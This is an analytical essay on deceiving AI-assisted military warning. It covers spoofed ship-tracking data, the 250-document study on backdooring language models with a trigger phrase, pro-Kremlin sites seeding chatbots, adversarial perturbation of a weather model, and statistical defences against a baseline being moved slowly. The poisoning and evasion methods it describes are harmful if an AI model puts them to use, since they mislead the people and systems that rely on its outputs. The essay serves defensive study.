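Most large ships on international voyages must use the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio to prevent collisions. Shore antennas and satellites pick up the broadcasts, and websites combine them into public maps. Warships are exempt from using AIS, but many turn it on near ports and in busy waters.

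On 4 and 5 February 2021, nine Swedish naval vessels appeared on these maps as if on manoeuvres in the Baltic. The Swedish navy told the newspaper Dagens Nyheter that the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, who analyses ship data for the environmental organisations SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, then found that the false tracks shared a pattern that ordinary broadcasts lacked. The pattern was in data that AIS messages contain but a ship's screen doesn't display, as he reported in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*.

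A computer search for the same pattern found nearly 100 naval vessels with suspect tracks between August 2020 and July 2021. Wired's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021) put the total at more than 100 warships from the United States, Russia and at least 14 European countries.

Bergman checked the results against free images from European satellites, some of which use radar, which works through cloud. He found images covering the place and time of suspect tracks from 15 vessels from seven countries, and none showed a ship where the track put it. When the same vessels broadcast without the suspect pattern, the images always showed a ship in the right place. This is strong evidence that the pattern identifies fakes. But 15 correct results out of 15 do not rule out an error rate of up to 18% among the rest, by the method applied earlier to Hamas's SIM cards.

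The evidence against individual tracks varies.

| Date | What the track showed | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2020 | The British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships off Ireland | A satellite image of empty sea, and photographs of the ships in port elsewhere |
| 17–23 September 2020 | The US survey ship Bruce C. Heezen entering the Baltic | A radar image showing two small trawlers but no 100-metre ship, and a genuine position near Virginia four days later |
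| 26 November 2020 | The USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad | The data pattern, and no news of a Russian reaction |
| 17 June 2021 | The USS Laboon passing through the Kerch Strait, which Russia had closed to foreign warships | The data pattern, and no news of a confrontation |
| 18–19 June 2021 | HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odessa to a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea | The data pattern, witnesses, and a live webcam showing both ships at the dock |

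There is strong evidence that the tracks are fake, but nobody has established who made them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, first suspected Russia but then noticed that someone had faked Russian ships' tracks too, according to Iowa Public Radio's *More Than 100 Falsified Ship Locations Cause Confusion At Sea* (2021). He thought Russia might have faked its own ships' tracks to divert suspicion, or that a third party might be responsible.

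It is also unclear how the false positions got into the public data. They came through shore stations, not satellites. One station in Poland supposedly received a broadcast from near Kiel, more than 300 miles away, although the usual range is at most about 60 miles. This suggests that somebody inserted the positions into the data feeds without transmitting them by radio. The organisers of simulated sailing races had already done something similar when they fed made-up yachts into a public AIS site. But nearby receivers also reported some of the false warships, which is harder to explain.

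### What an automated monitor would have concluded

There is no public evidence that a warning system acted on the false tracks, but it is fairly clear how a simple one would have reacted. A system that raised an alert whenever public AIS data showed a foreign warship entering territorial waters would have recorded incursions by 11 warships from NATO and allied countries into Russian waters near Kaliningrad and Murmansk or into the disputed waters around Crimea. It would also have recorded two Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters in June 2021, so each side would have appeared to be provoking the other.

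Checks for impossible speeds or positions on land would have caught few of these tracks. Whoever made them mostly placed the ships near ports and in crowded waters, where real warships tend to broadcast. Satellite images were better evidence, but the radar satellites covered any given place in Europe only about every other day, so a six-hour false track would have had roughly a one in eight chance of coinciding with an image.

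Iowa Public Radio noted that most warships turn AIS off on active duty, so the Russian navy would probably not have taken the false signals seriously. It also has its own radar. The signals were a greater danger to observers who relied on public data, including journalists, companies and any AI tool built on the same feeds.

False tracks can also cause a missed attack. On 23 June 2021, four days after a false track showed HMS Defender sailing to Crimea, the ship did sail through the disputed waters there, and Russia said that it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. A monitor that had learned from the false track to discount the ship's AIS position would have ignored a real confrontation.

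Unlike real exercises, however, false records can be found and removed. Once Bergman had found the pattern, he could search a year of data and mark every suspect track. A defender could then delete those tracks and retrain the model.

Other kinds of false position would be harder to remove. In the Strait of Hormuz, interference has given ships' satellite navigation receivers the wrong location, which the ships then broadcast over AIS, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. The ships and their transmitters are real, so a search for simulated broadcasts would probably miss these false positions. Replacing AIS with a secure system would be extremely expensive because it would mean changing hundreds of thousands of radios, Humphreys told Iowa Public Radio.

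### 250 documents

A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish there, so an attacker can try to plant documents that a developer will later collect. Researchers had often assumed that the attacker would need to control a minimum share of the training text. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they learn from more text.

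Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, giving the larger models proportionately more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models, repeating each set-up three times to check that the results were not due to chance.

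The attack was unreliable with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a small share of the training text, as the table shows.

| Model size in parameters | Training text in tokens | Share from the 250 documents |
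|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

This seems to conflict with Kloft and Laskov's result that the attacker's share of the data limits how far a baseline can move. The likely explanation is that the trigger phrase hardly ever appeared in honest text. The attacker supplied a tiny share of all the documents but almost every document containing the phrase, so there was very little honest data to counteract the attack. If so, the attacker's influence depends on their share of the data on the particular subject.

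The experiment's largest model was small by the standards of today's chatbots, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for a much larger one. The models were trained to produce gibberish, which is easy to measure and does little harm. Teaching a model something more complicated, such as writing insecure code after a trigger, might take more documents. Developers filter their training text and train models further before releasing them, and either step could remove or weaken the effect.

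Making a model underestimate the chance of an invasion would be a different goal from the one the experiment tested. An attacker who used a trigger phrase would have to get it into the material analysts gave the model at the right moment. Without a trigger, the attacker would need enough false documents to outweigh all the honest text about the same army, and the experiment did not test how many that would take. The experiment is good evidence that a large training set offers less protection than it appears to, but weak evidence about military forecasts.

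### The Pravda network

In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research organisation, suggested that the Pravda network might be aimed at the programs that collect text for AI language models. The network, which has no connection with the Russian newspaper, is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, yet the organisation estimated that they published at least 3.6 million articles a year.

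NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in an audit published in March 2025. It asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the network had spread, once neutrally, once assuming the claim was true, and once as someone openly trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of the 450 answers, and some linked to the network's articles as sources.

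A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues, August 2025), tested four popular chatbots and found much lower rates.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 10 | 4 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | About 33% | 5% |
| Answers that referred to the network's sites | 12% linked to them | 8% |

The chatbots in the second study described the material as unverified or disputed in most of the answers that mentioned the network's sites. They mainly mentioned the sites when asked about obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attributed these mentions more to a lack of good sources, known as a data void, than to successful manipulation of the models.

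The two audits used different questions and chatbots, so the difference between their rates doesn't mean either is wrong. NewsGuard's rate was bound to be higher because it chose claims the network was known to have spread and included prompts from someone who wanted the false answer. Its rate shows how chatbots behave under pressure more than what ordinary users see. Developers have since replaced most of the chatbots tested, so both audits' figures are out of date.

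Neither audit established that the chatbots had learned false claims in training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a link to a Pravda site may only mean that the search found it. In that case, the false page is closer to evasion than to poisoning. Asking the same questions with web search turned off would help distinguish these cases. A defender can block a website immediately but may have to retrain a model to remove a false claim it has learned.

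The data-void explanation is not very reassuring for military warning. Hardly any outlets report on a railway yard near a quiet border, though thousands cover a war once it has begun. A state that publishes most of the available text about its own garrisons, exercises and call-ups could strongly influence what a chatbot tells an analyst about them, much like the attacker who supplied nearly every document containing the trigger phrase. No public audit has tested chatbots on such questions.

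### A storm that was not coming

Weather forecasting offers clearer evidence that a small amount of false data can mislead a working model. Google's GenCast model learned to forecast the weather from historical records. It divides the atmosphere into a grid and predicts the grid's next state from the two most recent ones. It then uses each prediction to make the next one, further ahead.

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) carried out an evasion attack, making small changes to the two starting states without changing the model. The attacker first chooses a place and a result, such as strong winds over London. A program then estimates how small changes to the starting measurements would affect the forecast there and adjusts the measurements until the forecast moves towards that result.

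GenCast's design made this difficult. The model starts each prediction with random noise and removes it in many steps, and tracing the effect of a change back through all of them would take too much computing. The attack therefore traces fewer steps. It also keeps the changes within the range of ordinary measurement error and makes them average zero for each variable, such as temperature, so that no measurement looks obviously wrong.

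Imgrund and colleagues produced false forecasts of hurricanes, heat waves and heavy rain by changing less than 0.1% of the measurements used to make them. That is less data than a single polar-orbiting weather satellite supplies. The attack could also hide real danger. When they altered the data from before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the storm's forecast path no longer reached New Orleans. Even under ideal conditions, they detected the altered data less than 3.1% of the time.

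Weather services depend on nearly 100 satellites, which belong to countries with partly conflicting interests. Imgrund and colleagues concluded that services should delay using AI forecasting on a large scale unless they can fully trust their data.

The attacker in the experiment had two advantages that a real attacker might lack. Imgrund and colleagues changed the grid directly, after the stage where weather services combine readings from many sources, and assumed that someone who controlled a satellite could achieve the same effect. They also gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. That is realistic for weather, because developers publish most of the leading models, but a military warning model would normally be secret.

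How well the method would work on a military warning model depends on the model's inputs. A global weather grid contains so many measurements that changes too small to notice can add up to a different forecast. A model that reads 100 indicators, each recorded as present or absent, leaves far less room for small changes. Satellite images are more like the weather grid, since each contains millions of pixels. Military models can also use weather data itself, as in the Ukrainian model that forecasts drone attacks partly from the weather.

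### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), published by CNN that September, cites four people familiar with the episode. Two of them said armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

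Officials then looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst in Special Operations Command had written it with AI's help. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", according to CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and the format apparently made it look like any other report.

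In CNN's account, the tool produced the error. None of the published versions mentions an adversary or a planted document. Something false in the public information could have caused the error, but there is no evidence of that. A log of what the chatbot read and how it answered would show whether it happened.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying and did not say where it was going. The Pentagon and the special operations headquarters for the Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with discovering the problem, but CNN's own wording, which is more reliable, credits officials who examined the analyst's report.

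The episode is still relevant to deception because it shows how widely a false record can spread once it looks official. RYaN had a similar problem in the 1980s, when KGB reports that did not name their sources could make newspaper stories look like secret intelligence. An adversary could use the same weakness to plant a false report about a cargo, particularly if offices checked AI tools' output in different ways. CNN found that the US military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI output.

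A false report can also outlast the crisis. If nobody withdraws it from the archive, a model later trained on past intelligence reports would learn from it as though it were true. It is not publicly known whether anyone withdrew this report.

### What military writers propose

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes an article in PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, about deceiving an opponent's AI. The article lists three targets: data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include planting junk or corrupted examples and changing how a vehicle appears to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. Chinese forces might also strike data centres or flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to exhaust the opponent's computing power.

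A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers also lists "data pollution" and the insertion of backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, like the gibberish in the October 2025 experiment. These writings are good evidence that Chinese officers are interested in poisoning, but not that China has the access or the skill to poison a particular American model.

The Chinese training that Defense One describes is more traditional. In one night exercise in the Gobi Desert, the defenders set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units. The attackers' sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at the decoys. Firing revealed their guns' positions, and the attackers lost more than half of their firing units. This was battlefield evasion, and the deception had to work for only a few hours. Misleading a model that estimates the chance of war over months would require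 false evidence that stayed consistent for much longer.

PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, has warned that Chinese commanders may depend too heavily on AI and amplify errors in its training data. The newspaper suggests including deception in simulations so that officers practise recognising and overruling bad advice.

American officials have raised similar concerns. In August 2026 a special operations leader warned that deception using AI threatened future operations and made a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). Officials also expected AI to make an already murky information environment worse. They were warning about the future, not reporting a particular attack.

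*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) links the danger to how widely armed forces now use AI. The United States has used the Maven Smart System in targeting decisions against Iran. Russia, China and Israel are also adopting decision-support tools. Bresnick and Probasco argue that dependence on large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy, which could have profound consequences for civilians who use the same data. The false warships are an example, since merchant crews and fisheries researchers also rely on AIS.

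The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should covertly poison the data that adversaries use to train military AI, under the law that governs American covert action. Public data would offer one route. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an actor linked to Iran had used its Claude models to help build a program that tracked American naval positions from publicly available information. Anyone who could insert convincing false tracks into those sources might mislead such a program without breaking into it.

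### No public case against a warning model

No public case shows a state poisoning the training data of a military warning model. Nobody has proved who made the false ship tracks, and no military is known to have been harmed by them. Experimenters carried out the language-model and weather attacks on models they chose themselves. The Pravda network is a real campaign, but its effect on what models learn is disputed. The audits tested commercial chatbots.

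In the closest wartime precedent, the US Air Force placed sensors in the jungles of Laos during the Vietnam War and used computers to process their signals, hoping to find North Vietnamese supply traffic. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the project mildly successful at best and "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground". Feeding false signals to a military computer system is therefore at least half a century old, but this was evasion rather than poisoning because the system did not learn from the signals.

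The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no state has tried. A state that succeeded would keep quiet so the method kept working, and a victim that noticed would have reasons to hide the damage. Many victims would not notice, because a warning model's errors are hard to measure. Exposing the false warships required public data, a navy willing to say where its ships were, and independent satellite images, none of which outsiders would have for a classified warning model.

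Convincing proof would need to link a state's action to a change in a particular model. Investigators might find planted records in the training data, trace them to their author, and retrain the model without them to see whether its forecasts changed. Only the model's owner could do most of this, and only if it had kept the original data.

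## Detecting a baseline that is being moved

Unlike false ship tracks, real flights and exercises have to stay in the data, so a defender has to look for their effect on the baseline. Simple statistics detect that effect well, but they don't show why the baseline changed. To judge whether a change is deceptive, analysts also need some idea of what a deceiver would find worth doing.

### One more flight every ten days

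Suppose a country counts the military aircraft that its neighbour flies nearby. The daily count averages 10, with a standard deviation of 5. The neighbour then raises the average by one aircraft every ten days. On day 300 the average is 40, and 50 aircraft appear.

The country's warning system raises an alert when a count is more than three standard deviations above the baseline. The table shows how unusual 50 aircraft would be relative to each of four baselines.

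| Baseline | Average | Standard deviation | Distance of 50 aircraft from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous 60 days | 37 | 5.3 | 2.5 standard deviations |
| Previous 180 days | 31 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Previous 300 days | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Fixed reference from before the rise | 10 | 5 | 8 |

All three rolling baselines miss the 50 aircraft, and the longest does no better than the shortest. The longest baseline has a much lower average, but the rise has doubled the spread of its data, as irregular chaff did to the network detector's data. If the system updated the average but kept the original standard deviation of 5, the 180-day and 300-day baselines would both raise an alert.

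Before the rise, 26 aircraft would have set off the alarm. By day 300, with the 60-day baseline, it takes 53. The rise does make chance alerts more common, because the rolling average lags about three flights behind the true one. If the counts follow a bell curve, these alerts come about once every 200 days instead of once every 740, a change hardly anyone would notice within a year.

### Adding up small deviations

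The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, comes from factory quality control, where a machine may drift so slowly that no single product looks wrong. The test keeps a running total of small deviations from a fixed reference.

Each day, the system calculates how many standard deviations the count lies above the reference and subtracts an allowance, here 0.5, so that ordinary noise does not build up. It adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, the system sets it back to zero, and if it passes a threshold, here 5, the system raises an alert. In symbols, with *x* as the day's count,

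new total = max(0, old total + (*x* − 10)/5 − 0.5).

The next table applies this to the rising flights, ignoring random variation.

| Day | Average count | Standard deviations above the reference | Added to the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | 12.6 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 13.0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 14.0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.40 |
| 46 | 14.6 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 4.62 |
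| 47 | 14.7 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 5.06 |

The allowance cancels the rise for the first 25 days. After that the total grows by more each day, and it passes 5 on day 47, when the average is still less than one standard deviation above normal.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, applies the same settings to 15 random readings whose average rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. CUSUM flags the rise at the twelfth reading, while a plain three-standard-deviation alarm never goes off. CUSUM takes about 10 readings on average to detect a sudden rise of one standard deviation, and the plain alarm takes 44. The plain alarm detects a jump of three standard deviations slightly faster, so it makes sense to run both.

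Even when nothing changes, a CUSUM that tests for both rises and falls gives a false alarm about once every 465 days. That is tolerable for one indicator, but a defender who watched 100 of them would get about 78 false alarms a year.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) applies CUSUM to the data that AI systems receive. It describes this trade-off and gives 4 as a common threshold.

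| Threshold | Day it flags the rising flights | Average days between false alarms | False alarms a year from 100 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 168 | 218 |
| 5 | 47 | 465 | 78 |
| 6 | 50 | 1,277 | 29 |

The higher threshold is worth using against a slow rise. Raising it from 4 to 6 delays detection by five days but removes nearly nine in ten false alarms.

Real false alarm rates would probably be higher than these. The figures hold only if each day's count is independent of the last and the defender knows the true average and spread. Military flights bunch together in patrols and good weather, so several busy days in a row may be only weak evidence that the baseline is being moved. Weekly totals would reduce the problem but delay the alarm.

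### After the alarm

The alarm on day 47 would have gone off whether the neighbour had moved a training squadron to a nearby base, was trying to apply political pressure, or had begun conditioning the defender before an attack.

CUSUM gives analysts a rough estimate of the new level and of when the change began, which helps them look for a cause. In the example, the standard formula estimates a new average of about 13.7 and a start on day 26, but the true figures are 14.7 and day 1. The formula assumes a sudden jump, so it dates the start of a gradual rise too late.

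The test also stays in alarm after day 47, so it gives no extra warning when 50 aircraft appear. If nobody intervenes, the total reaches about 759 by day 300. Even if the neighbour then went back to 10 flights a day, the total would fall by only 0.5 a day and stay above the threshold for four more years.

Operators can set the total back to zero and keep the old reference, but the alarm then returns sooner each time, and from day 276 it goes off daily. If they instead adopt the new average as the reference, the test becomes useful again, but the neighbour gets another 47 days before the next alarm. Doing this repeatedly amounts to running a rolling baseline by hand, and after six such resets, on day 282, the accepted average is 38.

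The defender at least has a record of six alarms, all for rises. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of six rises in a row would be 1 in 64. A steadily expanding air force would produce the same record, so the record is still not evidence of deception. But it is a reason to examine the six changes together instead of approving each one separately.

### Why a clean record proves little

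Analysts often start with a neighbour's past behaviour when judging whether it is deceiving them. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) explains why this can mislead them. A government may have a double agent, an opponent's code that it has broken, or a routine that its opponent has come to rely on. It can use any of these to achieve surprise, but doing so may expose the trick and make it useless later. In Axelrod's model, the best policy is to wait until the stakes pass a certain threshold.

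The choice resembles a dice game in which a player pays for each roll and decides how high a roll to wait for. Axelrod's results match a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the last one pays $3 for each spot it shows.

| Lowest roll the player accepts | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 |
| 2 | $7.80 |
| 3 | $8.25 |
| 4 | $8.00 |
| 5 | $6.00 |
| 6 | −$3.00 |

The best player lets ones and twos pass and takes anything higher. An observer who saw this player roll only ones and twos might conclude that the player never takes the money.

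Suppose a defender thinks there is a 20% chance that its neighbour would use an exercise to cover an attack if the stakes were high enough. Fifty minor crises then pass without any deception. If the neighbour would have been honest in minor crises either way, the record has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the defender's estimate stays at 20%. However, a careless state that deceived at random in one crisis out of ten would get through 50 without deception only 0.5% of the time, so the same record would lower a 20% estimate of facing such a state to about 0.1%.

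Axelrod inferred that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large. He also thought that better observation technology might increase the potential for deception. This is plausible, since an adversary gains more by misleading a sensor that the other side trusts.

The resources a deception requires also affect its timing. In *Dynamic Information Manipulation Game* (2023), a manipulator can spread a limited amount of distortion over several stages. If distortion requires no resources, the manipulator should save all of it for the last stage. If it requires a lot, especially in large amounts, spreading it out can be better. This fits the military cases reasonably well. Russia needed almost no resources to claim, in the last days before its invasion, that it was withdrawing troops, while Egypt spread its exercises over five years.

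Axelrod's model has limits as a guide to invasions. It assumes the deceiver does not control the stakes, whereas a state planning a war largely chooses when they will be high. Conditioning also differs from using a double agent, because harmless exercises create the routine that the attack later exploits. Axelrod noted that if a means of deception is at risk of being lost every year, whether or not anyone uses it, its owner has a reason to exploit it in peacetime.

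He suggested that two states withdrawing forces could reduce the danger by agreeing to withdraw in stages of similar importance, so that neither ever reaches a point when cheating is worth much more than before.

### Signs that are expensive to fake

A defender can also ask which signs a deceiver would bother to fake. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, as a bank might for loans, and the other player then changes the details that the rule depends on. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) states that the change is worthwhile when it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth.

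A state preparing an attack wants the defender to classify its build-up as an exercise. Announcing a withdrawal does almost nothing to reduce its ability to attack. Releasing some reservists, as Egypt did two days before its attack, weakens the force a little. Sending the bridging equipment back to its depots would have made the canal crossing impossible, so it would have been good evidence of peaceful intent even if Egypt had known that Israel was looking for it.

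If attackers can fake a sign only up to a limit, the defender can allow for the faking. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) shows that the best rule of a simple type raises its threshold by the largest amount that anyone would find worth faking. Suppose a defender would ordinarily relax once 20% of the assembled troops had gone home, and an attacker would be willing to send home at most 15 percentage points more than it wanted to. The defender should then wait for 35%, because an attacker that would otherwise have sent home fewer than 20% would not find it worthwhile to reach that threshold.

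In the model, an honest army also sends more troops home to meet the higher standard. A real army exercising for its own reasons might not care enough to do so, and its neighbour would then get a false alarm. The value of the prize also matters. A government would not wreck a harvest by calling up farm workers to win a minor border dispute, but it might accept that loss to hide preparations for a war it expected to win.

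Announcements are the easiest signs to produce. In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) analyse reports that take no effort to send and that the receiver cannot check. Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, and the sender always wants the receiver to act on a number higher than the truth by *b*. They prove that reports can influence the receiver only if *b* is less than a quarter.

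The simplest informative report is "low" or "high", with a cutoff at *t*. The receiver's best guess is the middle of the range, *t*/2 for a low report and (1 + *t*)/2 for a high one. A sender exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two reports, so the number it wants, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between those guesses. This gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*, which is positive only when *b* is below 1/4. With a larger conflict of interest, every sender would report "high" and the receiver would learn nothing.

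Aryal and colleagues wrote about machine-learning companies and their users, but their reasoning also applies to a government that denies planning a surprise attack. The government wants others to believe something so far from the truth that they should disregard its denial. Aryal and colleagues also found that when the truth has several dimensions, some information can survive even a large conflict of interest, because the two sides may still agree on other matters. For example, a hostile navy's notice of where it will fire live missiles may be reliable, since it also wants to avoid hitting merchant ships.

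There is a case for deliberately relying less on signs that an opponent can partly manipulate. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a decision-maker who responds to a number that people can inflate. People differ in how much they inflate it, so the number reflects both what the decision-maker wants to know and how good each person is at gaming the rule. When the decision-maker gives the number more weight, people inflate it more and it becomes less informative.

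In Frankel and Kartik's example, a naive decision-maker gives the number a weight of 1. People respond by inflating the number, the decision-maker re-estimates the weight from the new data, and after repeated rounds the weight settles at 0.7. Frankel and Kartik prove that committing to a lower weight, perhaps 0.6, gives more accurate decisions because people inflate the number less. The new data would then seem to justify a weight of 0.75, but the decision-maker has to resist switching to it.

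A warning model that repeatedly retrains on recent data is likely to settle on a weight of about 0.7 for flight counts. But a lower weight works only if the other side knows about it and manipulates less as a result. A defender who secretly lowered the weight would lose information without discouraging any flights. Even a lower weight that the neighbour knew about would not discourage its training flights.

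### Nine feints

Theory can suggest which signs to trust, but it does not show how well anyone can recognise a deception in progress. In 2005 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in simulated street battles, using software from a programme called RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making).

In the experiment described in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006), five experienced players controlled 20 small teams of insurgents. A commander fought them with 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles, taking advice from the software in some games and from four human experts in others. Each pair of games had the same commander, mission and starting positions. Nobody told the insurgents' players whether the software or the experts were advising the commander, and they could not work it out.

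The players attempted nine feints, moves meant to draw attention to the wrong place. The software identified four and the human staff three. The difference is not statistically significant, and the software's four out of nine is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere between 14% and 79%. Ownby and Kott do not report how often either mistook a genuine move for a feint, so either may have raised many false alarms. They also do not report whether the same feints fooled both. If the software and the staff caught different ones, together they would have caught seven.

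The conditions favoured the advisers, because both sides had complete and accurate information about where every team was, and a two-hour game left no time for conditioning. The software forecast ordinary movement better than the staff did, with errors about half as large when predicting where enemy teams would be, but it still missed more than half of the feints.

*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) treats detecting deception as a separate problem from recognising plans. It discusses CADET, an earlier program that wrote detailed battle plans. Nine officers graded its plans and those of human staffs without knowing which were which, and the average grades were 4.2 and 4.4 out of 10. The judges never felt that CADET's plans took too little account of the enemy, even though CADET did not reason about deception. Good general performance is therefore weak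 evidence that a system can cope with deception.

AI has changed so much since 2005 that RAID's score is weak evidence of how current systems would perform. The test's design is still worth copying, because live opponents chose the deceptions and the software faced the same ones as human experts.

The remaining difficulty is learning about an opponent from data that the opponent has partly contaminated. Shi, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) studied this for computer networks in *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem*. The owner of a network learns which features attract an intruder by watching which machines the intruder attacks. An intruder who realises this can deliberately attack unattractive machines.

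Shi and colleagues proved that the owner can still estimate the intruder's preferences to within a factor of 1 + 3*ε* if the intruder alters no more than a share *ερ*/(4*αm*) of the records. Here *m* is the number of features, *ρ* is the chance that the intruder picks the least popular machine, and *α* measures how hard it is to separate the features' effects.

With ten features, *ρ* at 5%, *α* at 1 and *ε* at 0.1, the guarantee covers one altered record in 8,000, and the estimates could still be wrong by 30%. Learning might work with far more contamination, since the proof shows only that this level is safe. But the guarantee doesn't cover even one staged exercise in a record of a few dozen military exercises.

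### Practical defences and their costs

The easiest defence is to keep old references. In the flight example, storing one average and one standard deviation is enough to show that 50 aircraft are far above the original level. But someone has to adjust the reference whenever the counting rules change, as Taiwan's have. An old reference also sets off constant alarms once an army has really changed. Keeping a separate reference for each of several past years would help analysts find when the change began.

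Reviewing updates by hand takes more work. With overnight retraining, a person would have to approve 365 updates a year and would probably soon approve them without checking. It would be more practical to require a review only when CUSUM raises an alarm, which happened six times in the flight example. The model could keep learning until an alarm, though a cautious defender would keep the disputed data out of training during each review and accept that the model would adapt more slowly.

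A reviewer can still accept an innocent explanation every time, as Israeli officers did on the night before the Hamas attack. Reviewers can test an explanation by asking what else would be true if it were right. If flights have risen because a squadron has moved, satellite images should show its aircraft at the new base and fewer at the old one. Robust statistics such as ANTIDOTE's can reduce the number of bad updates, but not when the adversary supplies most of the data.

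Keeping indicators secret makes it harder for an adversary to know what to rehearse, but the secrecy may not last. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models someone who does not know the rule used to classify them and estimates it from data about other cases. An army could do something similar by noting which of its exercises prompt the defender to raise readiness. To protect the secret, the defender would sometimes have to avoid reacting to an indicator, which makes the indicator less useful.

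Revealing part of a rule is sometimes better than keeping all of it secret. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that partial disclosure can help honest people satisfy a rule without telling others enough to cheat. A defender could announce that it finds an exercise less threatening if foreign observers attend, but not disclose which supplies it watches. A neighbour with nothing to hide could then easily reassure the defender by inviting observers.

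A defender could also vary its indicators, for example by changing which depots and hospitals it watches most closely from month to month. Frankel and Kartik cite an argument by Braverman and Garg that some randomness in decisions can improve accuracy and reduce manipulation. But changing the sites would leave gaps in the record for each one, and an indicator with an incomplete baseline is harder to interpret.

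A defender can also test its warning model by having a team try to deceive it. The team could receive a copy of the model and a realistic budget, perhaps 20 exercises over five years, and try to arrange the exercises so that an invasion force no longer causes an alert. The staff should count false alarms as well as missed attacks, which would fill the gap in the RAID results. The test covers only the deceptions that the team can think of. Its results would also show how to defeat the model, so they would need as much protection as the model itself.

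None of these measures guarantees a warning, which is the main reason to be able to survive an attack that comes without one. Suppose being caught unprepared does 1,000 times as much harm as a week on alert, and an alert prevents all of that harm. An alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack that week is above 0.1%. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, frequent exercises had reduced the chance of attack after a build-up to 0.19%. This is still above that threshold, so the defender should go on alert after each build-up. But build-ups now appear in half of all weeks, so it would spend half its time on alert.

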